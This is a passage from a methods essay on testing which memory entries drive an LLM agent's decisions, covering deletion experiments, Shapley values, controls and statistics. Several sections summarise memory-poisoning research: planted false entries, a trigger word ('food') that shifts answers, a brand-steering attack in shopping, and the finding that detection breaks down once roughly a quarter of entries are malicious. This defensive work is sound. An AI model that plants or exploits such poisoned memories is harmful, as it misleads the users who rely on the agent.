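| Interaction | −0.8 | +0.8 |

For the note and the summary, the leave-one-out effects add up to zero, although the pair has a large effect. For the note and the rule, they add up to 1.6, twice the real total. The Shapley values add up correctly but are the same in both stores, so an experimenter can't use them to tell whether deleting one entry would change nothing or everything. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) similarly proves that two AI models with identical responses each receive a Shapley value of one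 half, even though either could be dropped without loss. The interaction does distinguish the two stores, because its sign differs between them.

Two entries can interact negatively even if they contain different information. "Orlo delivered late in March and April" and "Tarn charges $4 a ream" state unrelated facts, but either might be enough on its own to make the assistant order from Tarn. They are substitutes for this decision, but not for answering a question about Orlo's deliveries. A search for similar text would therefore miss some substitutes.

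Testing pairs can also fail. If the store contains three entries and any one is enough to produce the behavior, deleting two of them changes nothing, so the interaction between those two is zero. It becomes −0.8 only when the third is also gone. An experimenter has to measure the interaction with different sets of other entries present, or delete the whole group.

An entry can also interact with the model that reads it. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model must answer a question whose correct answer is equally likely to be yes or no. One model always gives the same answer, so its error rate is one half whether or not its memory has an entry with the correct answer. A capable model has an error rate of one half without the entry and zero with it. If a developer adds the entry and then switches to the capable model, the switch seems to account for the whole improvement, but if the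 developer switches first, the entry seems to. The measurements determine the joint improvement, but dividing it between the entry and the model requires a convention, such as the Shapley value's equal split.

### Finding harmful entries that hide each other

Yang and colleagues, who built MeClear to find harmful entries, prove that deleting entries one at a time can't find two that are substitutes. Suppose either entry lowers the score by Δ, and having both lowers it no further. The proof has four steps:

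1. With both entries present, the score is lower by Δ.
2. After one is deleted, the other still lowers the score by Δ. The score has not changed, so the leave-one-out effect is zero, and the same holds for the other entry.
3. Now add the entries in random order. Whichever harmful entry comes first lowers the score by Δ, and the one that comes later changes nothing.
4. Each is equally likely to come first, so each has a Shapley value of −Δ/2.

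With r such entries, every leave-one-out effect is still zero and every Shapley value is −Δ/r. These values shrink toward zero as r grows, so a fixed cut-off can miss a large group. MeClear flags entries with values below −0.05, so it would flag none of four copies that together lower the score by 0.2, because each would have a value of exactly −0.05.

The theorem assumes that the harm is the same whatever else the agent reads. In one published example, either of two false entries reduced the score from 1 to 0, so the theorem predicts −0.5 for each, but MeClear estimated −0.281 and −0.156. This is probably because adding a false entry before the useful one in the order doesn't lower the score, since the agent couldn't have answered yet anyway.

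To estimate Shapley values, MeClear draws 16 random orders of its five retrieved entries, runs the agent as it adds the entries one by one in each order, and averages the change in score from adding each entry. It saves every score so that no combination has to run twice. It then hides the most harmful entry, then the two most harmful, and so on, and checks which removal restores a correct answer. This requires a way to tell whether an answer is correct.

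With just 16 orders, the researchers' worst-case formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that all five estimates are within about 0.8 of their exact values, when scores run from 0 to 1. The practical error is evidently much smaller, since using 16 orders instead of four raised the share of planted entries that MeClear ranked at the top from 67.6% to 85.9%. But five entries have only 32 subsets, so an experimenter could run them all and avoid the sampling error.

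Testing every subset stops being practical for larger groups, because each extra entry doubles the number of subsets. *MemTrial* (2026) uses a fractional factorial design, which tests only a planned selection of combinations, such as eight instead of 16 for four factors. In the four-factor case, the estimate for each factor is mixed with the joint effect of the other three, so it is accurate only if that joint effect is negligible.

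### Where MeClear's advantage comes from

Yang and colleagues planted false entries in the memories of ten LoCoMo conversations and tested 745 cases. They kept a case only if the agent answered correctly without the false entries and failed with them. For substitutes, each entry also had to cause the failure alone, and for entries that do harm only together, each had to be harmless alone. The table shows how often the agent answered correctly after the cleanup:

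| Planted entries | Cases | Leave-one-out | MeClear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One harmful entry | 375 | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Two, either enough to cause the failure | 285 | 6.3% | 68.4% |
| Two, harmful only together | 85 | about 92% | 91.8% |
| All | 745 | 56.8% | 82.3% |

The figure of about 92% follows from the other three in its column. It makes sense because, when two entries do harm only together, deleting either one stops the harm.

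MeClear's overall advantage is 25.5 percentage points, and about 24 of those come from the substitute cases, which make up 38% of the test by design. In a store where harmful entries rarely repeat each other, MeClear would improve recovery by only a few points and need many more runs. It also hid an average of 0.6 harmless entries per case and picked out exactly the planted entries in 47.0% of cases.

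The Shapley formula may matter less than testing many combinations. ContextCite, which removes random parts of the input and fits a simple model to the outcomes, restored a correct answer in 81.5% of cases. Its difference from MeClear could be due to chance. ProxySPEX restored a correct answer less often (77.3%) but identified exactly the planted entries more often (54.2%).

### Deleting entries in sequence or in groups

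An experimenter who only wants to know which entries are enough for a decision can avoid averaging by looking for a small set of entries that preserves the decision made with the full memory. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026) did this in *Beyond Marginal Influence*, using 6,912 artificial cases they generated with known logic. In some cases either of two authorizations permitted an action, and in others the action needed two approvals.

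One method tested each entry against the full store and kept only those whose deletion changed the decision. The entries it kept were enough to produce the same decision in 66.7% of cases. A sequential method permanently removed each entry whose deletion didn't change the decision, then tested the next one against the smaller store. The entries it kept were enough in every case, because once one of two substitutes is gone, deleting the other changes the decision. A faster version deleted whole blocks of entries and split a block in half only if deleting it changed the decision. It also succeeded in every case, and needed an average of 11 tests instead of 30.

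The order of testing determines which substitute remains, so the remaining entry is not necessarily the one the agent used. If the experimenter tests the Orlo note before the April summary, the note is removed and the summary is kept, whereas testing them in the opposite order keeps the note.

When Subrahmanyam and Choudhary had four language models make the decisions, the block method always preserved the decision. But the entries it kept contained the required evidence in only 59% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. The decisions were yes or no, so a model could reach the same answer without the evidence. An experimenter could catch some of these cases by recording the agent's stated reason or repeating the task with different details.

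The researchers created these combinations on purpose, so neither benchmark measures how common they are in real memory stores. *UpliftMem* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that they matter elsewhere. Its retriever learns to predict the value of a whole set of entries. In tests of when an agent should use its memory, scoring whole sets led to correct decisions more often than scoring entries independently, by 9.0 points with one model and 8.8 points with another. If entries' effects just added up, scoring whole sets should have had little advantage.

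### Adding a check for consistency

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) still deletes entries one at a time, but combines the results with evidence from the text of the memory store. It studies an attack in which a user plants malicious entries through ordinary conversation. In a question-answering task, the planted entries taught the agent to shift its answer labels whenever a question contained the word "food". In a shopping task, they led an agent looking for toothbrushes to buy a particular brand.

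After harmful behaviour appears, MemAudit deletes each retrieved entry in turn, reruns the task and records how much the harm falls. It also compares every entry with similar ones in the store and gives a high score to those that contradict their neighbours. The final ranking gives the deletion score a weight of 0.6 and the consistency score 0.4. The researchers removed the top-ranked entries and measured how often the attack still succeeded:

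| Task | Model | Before removal | Deletion score only | Consistency score only | Both |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions | GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Questions | GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Questions | DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping | DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

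Each score on its own missed entries that the combination caught, but the result depends heavily on the weights. With a deletion weight of 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, the attack still succeeded in 19% to 40% of attempts. The same weight was best for both tasks and all three models, but both tasks used the same kind of attack, and other attacks may need a different weight.

MemAudit also stopped working when the store contained many planted entries. In the question task, the attack never succeeded after removal when up to 20% of the entries were malicious (DeepSeek's rate at 20% is 0% in this comparison but 10% in the table). The attack succeeded in 40% to 70% of attempts when 25% of the entries were malicious, and in at least 90% when half were. In the shopping task, the attack's success rate after removal rose from zero when 15% of the entries were malicious to at least 80% when 24% were.

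Tan and colleagues explain that planted entries begin to reinforce one another. Deleting one has little effect when others can cause the same behaviour, and malicious entries that match one another no longer look inconsistent. This explanation fits the theorem about substitutes, but they report only the combined score at these densities, so it is unclear which of the two scores failed first. They suggest restoring an earlier version of a heavily poisoned store.

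The consistency score is useful for choosing what to delete, but it is not evidence that an entry affected behaviour. A correct update such as "Orlo has delivered on time since June" would look suspicious because it contradicts several older notes. A group of entries that agree with one another but disagree with the rest of the store may be worth deleting together.

### Why usage logs can't replace deletions

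All these methods need extra runs. An agent's ordinary log records which entries the retriever returned for each task and whether the agent succeeded. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that if every episode retrieves exactly k entries, a very common setting, no entry's value can be determined from the log alone, however many episodes it contains.

Four entries are enough to see why. Suppose the retriever returns two at a time, the log covers all six pairs, and the success rate is a baseline plus the values of the two entries. Here are two possible sets of values:

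| | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline with no entries | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Entry A | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Entry B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Entry C | 0.1 | 0 |
| Entry D | 0 | −0.1 |

Both columns predict a success rate of 0.7 with A and B and 0.2 with C and D, and they agree on the other four pairs, so we can't tell from the log whether D is useless or harmful. In general, lowering every value by s and raising the baseline by k × s leaves every prediction unchanged. Only the differences between values are certain. For example, A is worth 0.2 more than B in both columns. Running the agent with A alone would distinguish them, because one column predicts 0.5 and the other 0.6.

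The theorem also holds when entries interact. Determining all the values and pairwise interactions takes at least three different retrieval sizes. Two other common practices limit what can be learned from a log. If two entries always appear together, their contributions can't be separated, so a useless entry may get credit for a useful one's effect. If every question has its own private store and comes up only once, the log can determine at most one value per question. Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 memory benchmarks and found that none determined the value of any entry.

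Changing only k from task to task may not help. If the retriever always takes the top of the same ranking, the larger selections contain the smaller ones, and the ambiguity can remain. Retrieving three, five or eight entries this way determined only 0.1% of the values on a shared store built from the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA.

Behnam's remedy, LEDGER, varies the number of entries and fills about 40% of the places with whichever of the 20 most relevant entries the agent has seen least often. It merges entries that always appear together and reports a value only if the log determines it. On the same HotpotQA store, LEDGER raised the share of determined values to 79.7%.

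Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points because the less familiar entries sometimes displaced evidence that the agent needed. On LoCoMo, accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Ordinary retrieval found only 24% of the relevant entries there, compared with 93% on HotpotQA, so there was less needed evidence to displace. These figures exclude the effect of putting all questions into one shared store, which lowered accuracy on LongMemEval by 16 to 21 points, depending on the model.

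LEDGER's results on real benchmarks also assume that entries do not interact, so a value it reports as determined may still be wrong for an entry that matters only in combination. Allowing for pairs in the HotpotQA store would mean estimating about 4.4 million quantities from 7,200 episodes. LEDGER's estimates are also associations rather than causal effects, because the retriever chooses entries according to the question, and some questions are easier than others.

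The same reasoning applies to some deletion experiments, although Behnam's theorem is about logs. If the retriever fills the gap after every deletion, the agent still sees k entries each time, so the experiment can measure only differences between entries. If every entry in the store were equally useful, no deletion would show an effect. Hiding an entry from frozen retrieval results avoids this problem because the agent then sees k − 1 entries. Adding runs with no memory also provides a second set size, which is enough if the entries' effects add up but not if they interact.

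### Whether a Shapley value answers the right question

The main objection to Shapley values is that they average over memory stores the agent never has. With five entries, the comparison between the full set and the set minus one entry gets one fifth of the weight. The other four fifths go to comparisons in which at least one more entry is missing. If the question is why the assistant avoided Orlo on the second of June, most of those comparisons are irrelevant.

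*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) makes a related distinction between average contributions, which Shapley values measure, and the cause of a single event, which they do not identify. Suppose the retriever returned the Orlo note on the second of June and would have returned the April summary only if the note had been missing. Each could have a Shapley value of 0.4 when calculated over the whole store, even though the assistant never saw the summary. Calculating the values over the retrieved entries alone gives the summary no credit but still doesn't establish that the assistant used the note.

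Some of the sets being averaged may also make no sense. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) shows that Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features of a model's input and none to relevant ones, and attributes this partly to counting sets that should be excluded. In a memory store, such a set might include "Same problem as last month" without the entry that describes the problem.

A single deletion also tests the agent with a store it never had, so the objection that Shapley values rely on such stores is weaker than it first appears. A developer may also have good reason to care about smaller stores. Entries expire and the retriever returns different combinations for different tasks, so an entry that is redundant now may later be the only copy. But then the average should give more weight to the stores the agent is likely to have, whereas the Shapley formula gives every store size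 the same total weight.

*Responsibility and blame* defines a measure for single events with a yes-or-no outcome. An entry's degree of responsibility is 1/(m + 1), where m is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that entry. If the note and the summary were each enough to produce the outcome, one must be removed before the outcome depends on the other, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. If the assistant needed both the note and the rule, each has a responsibility of 1. The measure therefore distinguishes between the two stores that had identical Shapley values.

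Responsibility is less sensitive than the Shapley value to the size of a contribution. In one example, two people are equally responsible for a harm, although intuitively the one who dumped 900 pounds is more to blame. Similarly, a detailed complaint about Orlo and a vague remark could be assigned equal responsibility, while their Shapley values would differ if the complaint had more influence on its own.

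Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid hypothetical stores by analysing only the run that took place. They argue that any rerun can change the later messages and so no longer explains the original run. Their method asks a language model to trace each scored part of the output back to the messages that support it, then divides the credit along those links. In a medical workflow with three agents, the method used 86% fewer model calls than an exhaustive Shapley calculation and ranked the agents similarly (a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is the same order).

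This approach might trace the office assistant's statement "I avoided Orlo because it has been late" back to the Orlo note. But the assistant could write that sentence and still have chosen Tarn for its price. In more complex workflows, Jiang and colleagues also found agents that contributed little content to the final answer but whose failure did a lot of damage. A trace is therefore a good way to choose which entries to delete together, but the experimenter still has to delete them to find out whether the decision depended on them.

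## Designing an experiment that separates the explanations

Each way of misreading a deletion has its own control, and every control leaves something uncertain:

| Confound | Likely error | Control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies or summaries of the entry remain | False null | Delete everything written from the same source | Copies with no recorded source |
| Other entries imply the fact | False null | Delete a cut | Sufficient sets nobody has found |
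| The model recovers the fact from its weights, reasoning or a lookup | False null | Compare with an empty store, with lookups allowed and blocked | Which source the agent used while it still had the entry |
| The agent never saw the entry | False null | Check the retrieval log and use relevant tasks | Whether an entry the agent saw had any influence |
| Another entry takes the deleted one's place | Either | Freeze the retrieved entries | What a permanent deletion would do |
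| The edit changes headings, numbering or length | Usually a false positive | Sham edit | Whether the sham is neutral |
| The model ignores or distrusts the new text | Either | Let the agent write new notes from a changed history | Other effects of the changed history |
| Entries substitute for one another | False null | Delete them in combination | Combinations nobody tested |
| Entries work only together | Double counting | Delete them in combination | Combinations nobody tested |
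| Runs differ by chance | Either | Enough runs, with the analysis fixed in advance | Effects too small to detect |

### The conditions in order

The supplier example can combine most of these controls in one experiment. All of its numbers are invented. The office assistant reads its whole memory store at the start of each session, so deleting one entry cannot move another up. Orlo comes first in the firm's catalogue, and an assistant with no notes usually orders from it. The experimenter hides the courier's website in every condition. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the store, as in the forgetting benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, and ends when the assistant orders printer paper.

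The experimenter first runs the agent with its memory store intact in two separate batches, which should differ only by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used this null test to check a method for measuring whether further training has changed a model's behaviour. Across 40 model set-ups, two batches from the same set-up typically differed by about 3 percentage points on one group of questions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, about as many as expected by chance. The same unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so the experimenter should run all the conditions on one server and alternate between them.

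The no-memory baseline comes next because it can end the experiment early. If the assistant avoids Orlo just as often with an empty store, the store has little effect on that choice, so there is little to explain. The experimenter then runs a sham edit, using the same software to delete a note about toner. If this changes the assistant's choice of paper supplier, the experimenter must fix the editing procedure before editing the Orlo note.

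After deleting the Orlo note alone, the experimenter deletes all seven entries that support the fact: the complaint, the four entries the system wrote from it, and the two records of when the April order was due. The experimenter rebuilds the April summary and the spring review from their remaining sources. This edit is much larger, so it needs its own sham, which removes and rebuilds the same number of entries about a toner order. Before running the task, the experimenter questions the model about the remaining Orlo entries, as described earlier, to check that no support is left.

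### Changing the fact and putting the note back

Deletion can show that behaviour changes when an entry is missing, but not that the entry's content caused the change. To test this, the experimenter changes the fact instead of deleting it, swapping Orlo and Velo in every entry about the late deliveries so that the memory store now records two late deliveries by Velo. The entries keep their number, length and style, and remain consistent with one another. If the assistant uses the information, it should start to avoid Velo, but if the edit has merely confused it, it has no reason to do so.

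*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* shows for robots that the direction of the change matters. In a task where a robot had to return a block to its original tray, switching only the robot's memory changed its movements in all 64 pairs of test histories, but the robot chose the right tray with both memories on every repeat in only 20 pairs. In another task, the movements always changed, but both memories led to the same choice. A test that checked only for a change in movement would have been positive every time.

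Finally, the experimenter inserts only the Orlo note into the store that has lost all support for the fact. This tests whether the note is enough to produce the behaviour, whereas deletion tests whether the note is necessary for it. Unlike the single-entry test in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, this insertion test keeps the assistant's other notes in place. It is also a positive control. If the note has no effect when nothing else supports the fact, then a null result from deleting it is not evidence of redundancy.

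If inserting the note makes the assistant avoid Orlo, that doesn't prove that the note caused the original behaviour. A new note saying that Orlo had gone bankrupt would also make the assistant avoid it.

The experimenter should run these conditions on more than one kind of task. *ConMem* (2026), a method for deciding which memories an agent should keep, compares responses with and without a memory on requests where the memory is relevant, requests where it is irrelevant, and requests where something has changed so that relying on it would be a mistake. For the Orlo note, these could be an order for paper, a room booking, and an order placed after Orlo has switched to a better courier. If an edit to the note changes how the assistant books rooms, the edit has side effects.

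The model's settings must also stay fixed, because an effect can appear at one setting and vanish at another. Kaplan compared a model trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful with one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the first model gave the desired answer to questions about self-interest 30 points less often. With reasoning on, Kaplan could not distinguish the two. Similarly, deleting a memory might have no effect on an assistant that reasons at length but a large effect on the same assistant in a faster mode.

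### Two possible results

Suppose the experimenter runs each condition 200 times and records how often the assistant avoids Orlo. Here are two ways the experiment might turn out:

| Condition | Result A | Result B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intact store | 90% | 90% |
| Empty store | 30% | 30% |
| Small sham: delete a toner note | 90% | 66% |
| Delete the Orlo note | 88% | 64% |
| Large sham: delete the toner order's entries | 86% | 62% |
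| Delete all support for the fact | 36% | 60% |
| Exchange Orlo and Velo | 16% | 65% |
| Insert the Orlo note after deleting all support | 82% | 62% |

In result A, the assistant depends on the information in Orlo's record, and the other entries supply it when the note is gone. Deleting the note alone therefore barely matters, but deleting all the support lowers avoidance to 36%, 50 points below the matching sham. An experimenter who deleted only the note might wrongly conclude that the assistant ignores Orlo's record. Exchanging the names confirms that content is responsible. Suppose the assistant orders from Velo in 20% of runs after the full deletion and in 2% after the exchange. Confusion would not explain why it avoided Velo in particular.

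In result B, deleting the note about Orlo lowers avoidance by 26 points, but deleting a note about toner lowers it by 24, so the first drop is not strong evidence that the Orlo note matters. Avoidance is between 60% and 66% for every store that went through the editing software, whatever the store contains about Orlo. Perhaps the software lowered avoidance by dropping a heading such as "Check these notes before ordering" each time it saved the file.

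The experimenter can conclude from result B that the 26 points are not an effect of the note. They can't conclude that Orlo's record is irrelevant, because without the heading the assistant may have given all its notes less weight. The remedy is to compare the files character by character, repair the software and rerun the edited conditions.

### Thorough edits and natural edits

Controlling for redundancy makes it harder to keep the memory store looking normal. Deleting only the Orlo note leaves a store that looks normal, but six other entries still support the fact. Deleting all seven removes that support but leaves a paper delivery on 14 April that nobody seems to have ordered. The assistant's behavior might then change because of that gap, or because the seven entries also held other information it needed.

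A two-by-two design reduces the conflict. It varies whether the note is present and, separately, whether the other support is present. Four of the conditions in result A already form such a design:

| | Other support present | Other support removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Note present | 90% | 82% |
| Note absent | 88% | 36% |
| Effect of the note | 2 points | 46 points |

The two stores in the right-hand column have the same unexplained delivery and the same missing entries, and differ only in one short, ordinary note. Any damage from the large deletion affects both, so it cancels when the experimenter subtracts 36 from 82. The left-hand column shows how much the note matters when the other entries are still in the store. The interaction is −44 points, so the note and the other entries are substitutes.

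The damage cancels out only if it affects both stores equally. The assistant may rely on the one remaining note more than it would in a normal store because it has little other information, in which case the 46-point figure is too high.

*Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) found a similar overlap between two features of a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. One feature raised the quality score by 0.51 when the other was off and by 0.27 when the other was on. Testing it at only one of these settings would have misrepresented its value.

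Another way to address the conflict is to have the assistant rebuild its memory from an altered history, here one without the complaint and the April order, so that a thorough edit looks natural. But the assistant rewrites everything at once, so an experiment that uses only a rebuilt store measures the effect of the whole episode rather than of the note.

The experimenter can combine the two designs by putting several rebuilt stores in the right-hand column of the table, with and without the original Orlo note inserted. Suppose the assistant avoids Orlo in 80% of runs with the note and 40% without it. The note's effect is then 40 percentage points instead of 46, so gaps left by the deletion can't explain most of the earlier figure. Leaving the April order out of the new history works better here than making it arrive on time, because a record of an on-time delivery would contradict the inserted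 note.

Even so, nothing in the new history would have led the assistant to write that note. The robot researchers used another check that would suit rebuilt memories. They made two versions of each history, which differed in an irrelevant detail (the route the robot had taken), and counted an effect of memory only if it appeared with both versions.

### How many runs are enough

The island researchers ran each copy of an agent five times on each goal and compared the copies with a Mann–Whitney test. This test puts the ten scores in order and measures how far the two groups separate. If an edit has no effect and no scores are tied, all 252 ways of dividing ten scores into two groups of five are equally likely. In only two of them does one group have the five highest scores. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

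2 / 252 ≈ 0.008

*Is this machine playing?* made twelve such comparisons (three agents with four goals each) and describes no correction for their number. With twelve chances, a result that would be rare in one test becomes fairly likely somewhere. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 12 ≈ 0.0042

With five runs per copy, no result from an exact test could pass this threshold, however large the effect. With six runs, the smallest possible p-value would have been 2/924, or about 0.002, which passes.

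The island results may still reflect more than chance. The study reports four differences across twelve tests. If the edits had no effect and the tests were independent, four or more p-values would fall below 0.05 only about 0.2% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a less strict correction, limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It could accept two results with p-values of 0.008, because its threshold for the second-smallest of twelve p-values is 0.0083. The researchers could also have named one main goal for each agent in advance, which would have left three tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.017.

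Any correction an experimenter uses has to count every comparison. *evalci* (2026), a statistics library for model evaluations, enforces this by correcting across all pairs of models, including pairs the user might not have reported.

The supplier experiment has a yes-or-no outcome, which carries less information per run than a score. To detect a change in a rate from p₁ to p₂ in 80% of experiments, at the usual 5% threshold, each condition needs about

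n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. For a fall from 80% to 60% this comes to about 80. With a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests it rises to about 140. A fall from 90% to 60% needs only about 30, while a fall from 90% to 85% needs nearly 700.

These numbers are large because agents vary so much between identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had coding agents attempt 500 programming tasks ten times each. The gap in overall success rate between the best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Results still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimize randomness in a model's choice of words. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

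Results on single tasks are even less predictable. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% on all five, so more than a third of the tasks had both successes and failures across identical attempts. If an experimenter ran such a task once with a note and once without it, any difference could easily be luck. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) calculated that its benchmark needed about 21 runs of each version to detect a model upgrade, and 39 to 113 to distinguish one coding agent from another.

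More runs of the same task help only up to a point. Repeating one paper order 200 times measures that request precisely but reveals little about other orders. Kaplan worded each question six ways but treated the question, not the wording, as the independent unit, since answers to different versions of a question tend to agree. Ten kinds of order with 20 runs each would give the supplier experiment a broader basis, provided the analysis treats each kind of order, not each run, as the independent unit. Every condition should use the same ten kinds so that they can be compared on each kind. Kaplan credits *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) with explaining why comparing two models on the same questions is more powerful than comparing their averages.

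### When no difference is evidence of no effect

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that a deletion had no effect, because the data may fit zero effect and a large effect equally well. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call interpreting such results as "no difference" one of the most widespread errors in science.

An equivalence test can provide evidence that any effect is too small to matter. The experimenter first decides how large an effect would matter. For the supplier experiment, suppose the firm would keep the note only if deleting it changed at least one order in ten, which gives a margin of 10 percentage points in either direction. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a fall of 10 points or more and a rise of 10 points or more. If both do so at the 5% level, the experimenter can conclude that any effect is smaller than the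 margin. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin gives the same answer.

In result A, the assistant avoided Orlo in 90% of runs after the small sham and 88% after the deletion of the note. The interpretation of that 2-point difference depends on the number of runs:

| Runs per condition | 90% interval for the fall in avoidance | Conclusion with a margin of 10 points |
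|---:|---:|---|
| 50 | −8 to +12 points | Inconclusive |
| 200 | −3 to +7 points | Any effect is smaller than the margin |

Neither difference is significant in an ordinary test, but only the larger experiment supports the claim that deleting the note has no practical effect. With very many runs, a difference can be statistically significant yet too small to matter.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the equivalence margin in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. An experimenter who sets it after seeing the data can always choose one wide enough to claim equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) sensibly uses margins derived from the data only to show which effects the data exclude, not to establish equivalence. In one replication with 33 cases, it estimated an effect close to zero, −0.08 standard deviations. It treats this result as inconclusive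 because the data could rule out only effects of about 0.43 standard deviations or more.

Researchers rarely follow this advice. Developers often compress language models to make them cheaper to run, then describe the smaller version as equivalent to the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked 16 such claims and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance.

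A narrow margin is expensive. If both conditions have the same true rate p and the margin is m, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

runs per condition. With p at 90%, this is about 154 runs for a margin of 10 points and 617 for a margin of 5. If the deleted note might be causing leaks of private information, even 5 points could be far too lax, and a margin of 2 points needs nearly 3,900 runs. Singh uses 0.84 in place of 1.282. That figure is right for detecting a difference, but in an equivalence test with no true difference it gives only 60% power, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. Singh's published sample sizes are therefore too small by about 28%.

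Equal averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them. The experimenter can check for this by comparing the number of kinds of order that change after the deletion with the number that change between the two intact batches.

### Choosing entries before seeing the results

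An experimenter who deletes twenty entries and reports only the largest effect will usually overstate it, because the largest estimate tends to be partly luck. In Kaplan's study, a preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour, and he chose the two that had shifted most clearly for further study. One had fallen by about 18 points, but it fell by 12 when he repeated the experiment with new questions. Some shrinkage is normal after such a choice, though the preliminary estimate was imprecise, so other explanations are possible.

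The supplier experiment can avoid this by using one set of orders to find promising entries and another to measure their effects. Before the second stage, the experimenter should write down the entries, the tasks, the main comparison, the margin, the number of runs and the reasons for excluding a run. The robot researchers chose their test cases without looking at how the robot acted. They excluded a pair if its two current situations did not match exactly, and never replaced a pair after seeing the action. A similar rule for the assistant might exclude runs in which the ordering system crashed, but not runs in which the assistant stopped to ask a manager, since the edit may have caused that.

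### The cost of testing entries together

A full factorial design, which tests every combination of entries, takes 16 versions of the store for four entries and more than a million for twenty. If each entry can also appear in an altered form, the number triples instead of doubling with each added entry. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) needed 27 conditions for three factors with three levels each.

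Adding conditions need not require proportionally more runs. A four-entry store has 16 versions, one for each combination of entries kept or deleted. If 160 runs are spread evenly over these versions, each entry is present in 80 runs and absent in 80, so all four comparisons can use the same runs. But each comparison then averages over stores in which other entries are missing, as a Shapley value does, so it can differ greatly from the leave-one-out effect, which is the effect of deleting only that entry from the full store.

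Interactions are harder to measure than single effects because they are differences between differences. Detecting a 20-point interaction takes about twice as many runs per condition as detecting a 20-point simple effect, and four conditions instead of two, so an experiment that needed 160 runs for the simple effect would need about 640 for the interaction. In *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, the overlap between the two features was the largest of the six pairwise interactions, but its 95% interval only just excluded zero with a sample of 759.

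A fractional factorial design saves runs but can lose information about how pairs interact. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) studied four aids for an agent that sets up scientific simulations, one of them a page of notes from earlier runs. Its design was based on eight of the 16 possible combinations, chosen in a way that mixes the pair interactions with one another. With four memory entries A, B, C and D, the same design could not distinguish an interaction between A and B from one between C and D. An experimenter looking for entries that substitute for each other would have to add more combinations.

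For most questions about a single entry, the two-by-two design needs fewer conditions. It treats all the other supporting entries as one group, so it needs only four conditions however many entries the group contains. It can't show which copy the assistant used in place of the Orlo note. If the group has a large effect, the experimenter can split it in half and test each half with the note absent. If deleting the whole group along with the note has no more effect than the sham, and an equivalence test confirms this, the experimenter has little reason to test the smaller combinations.
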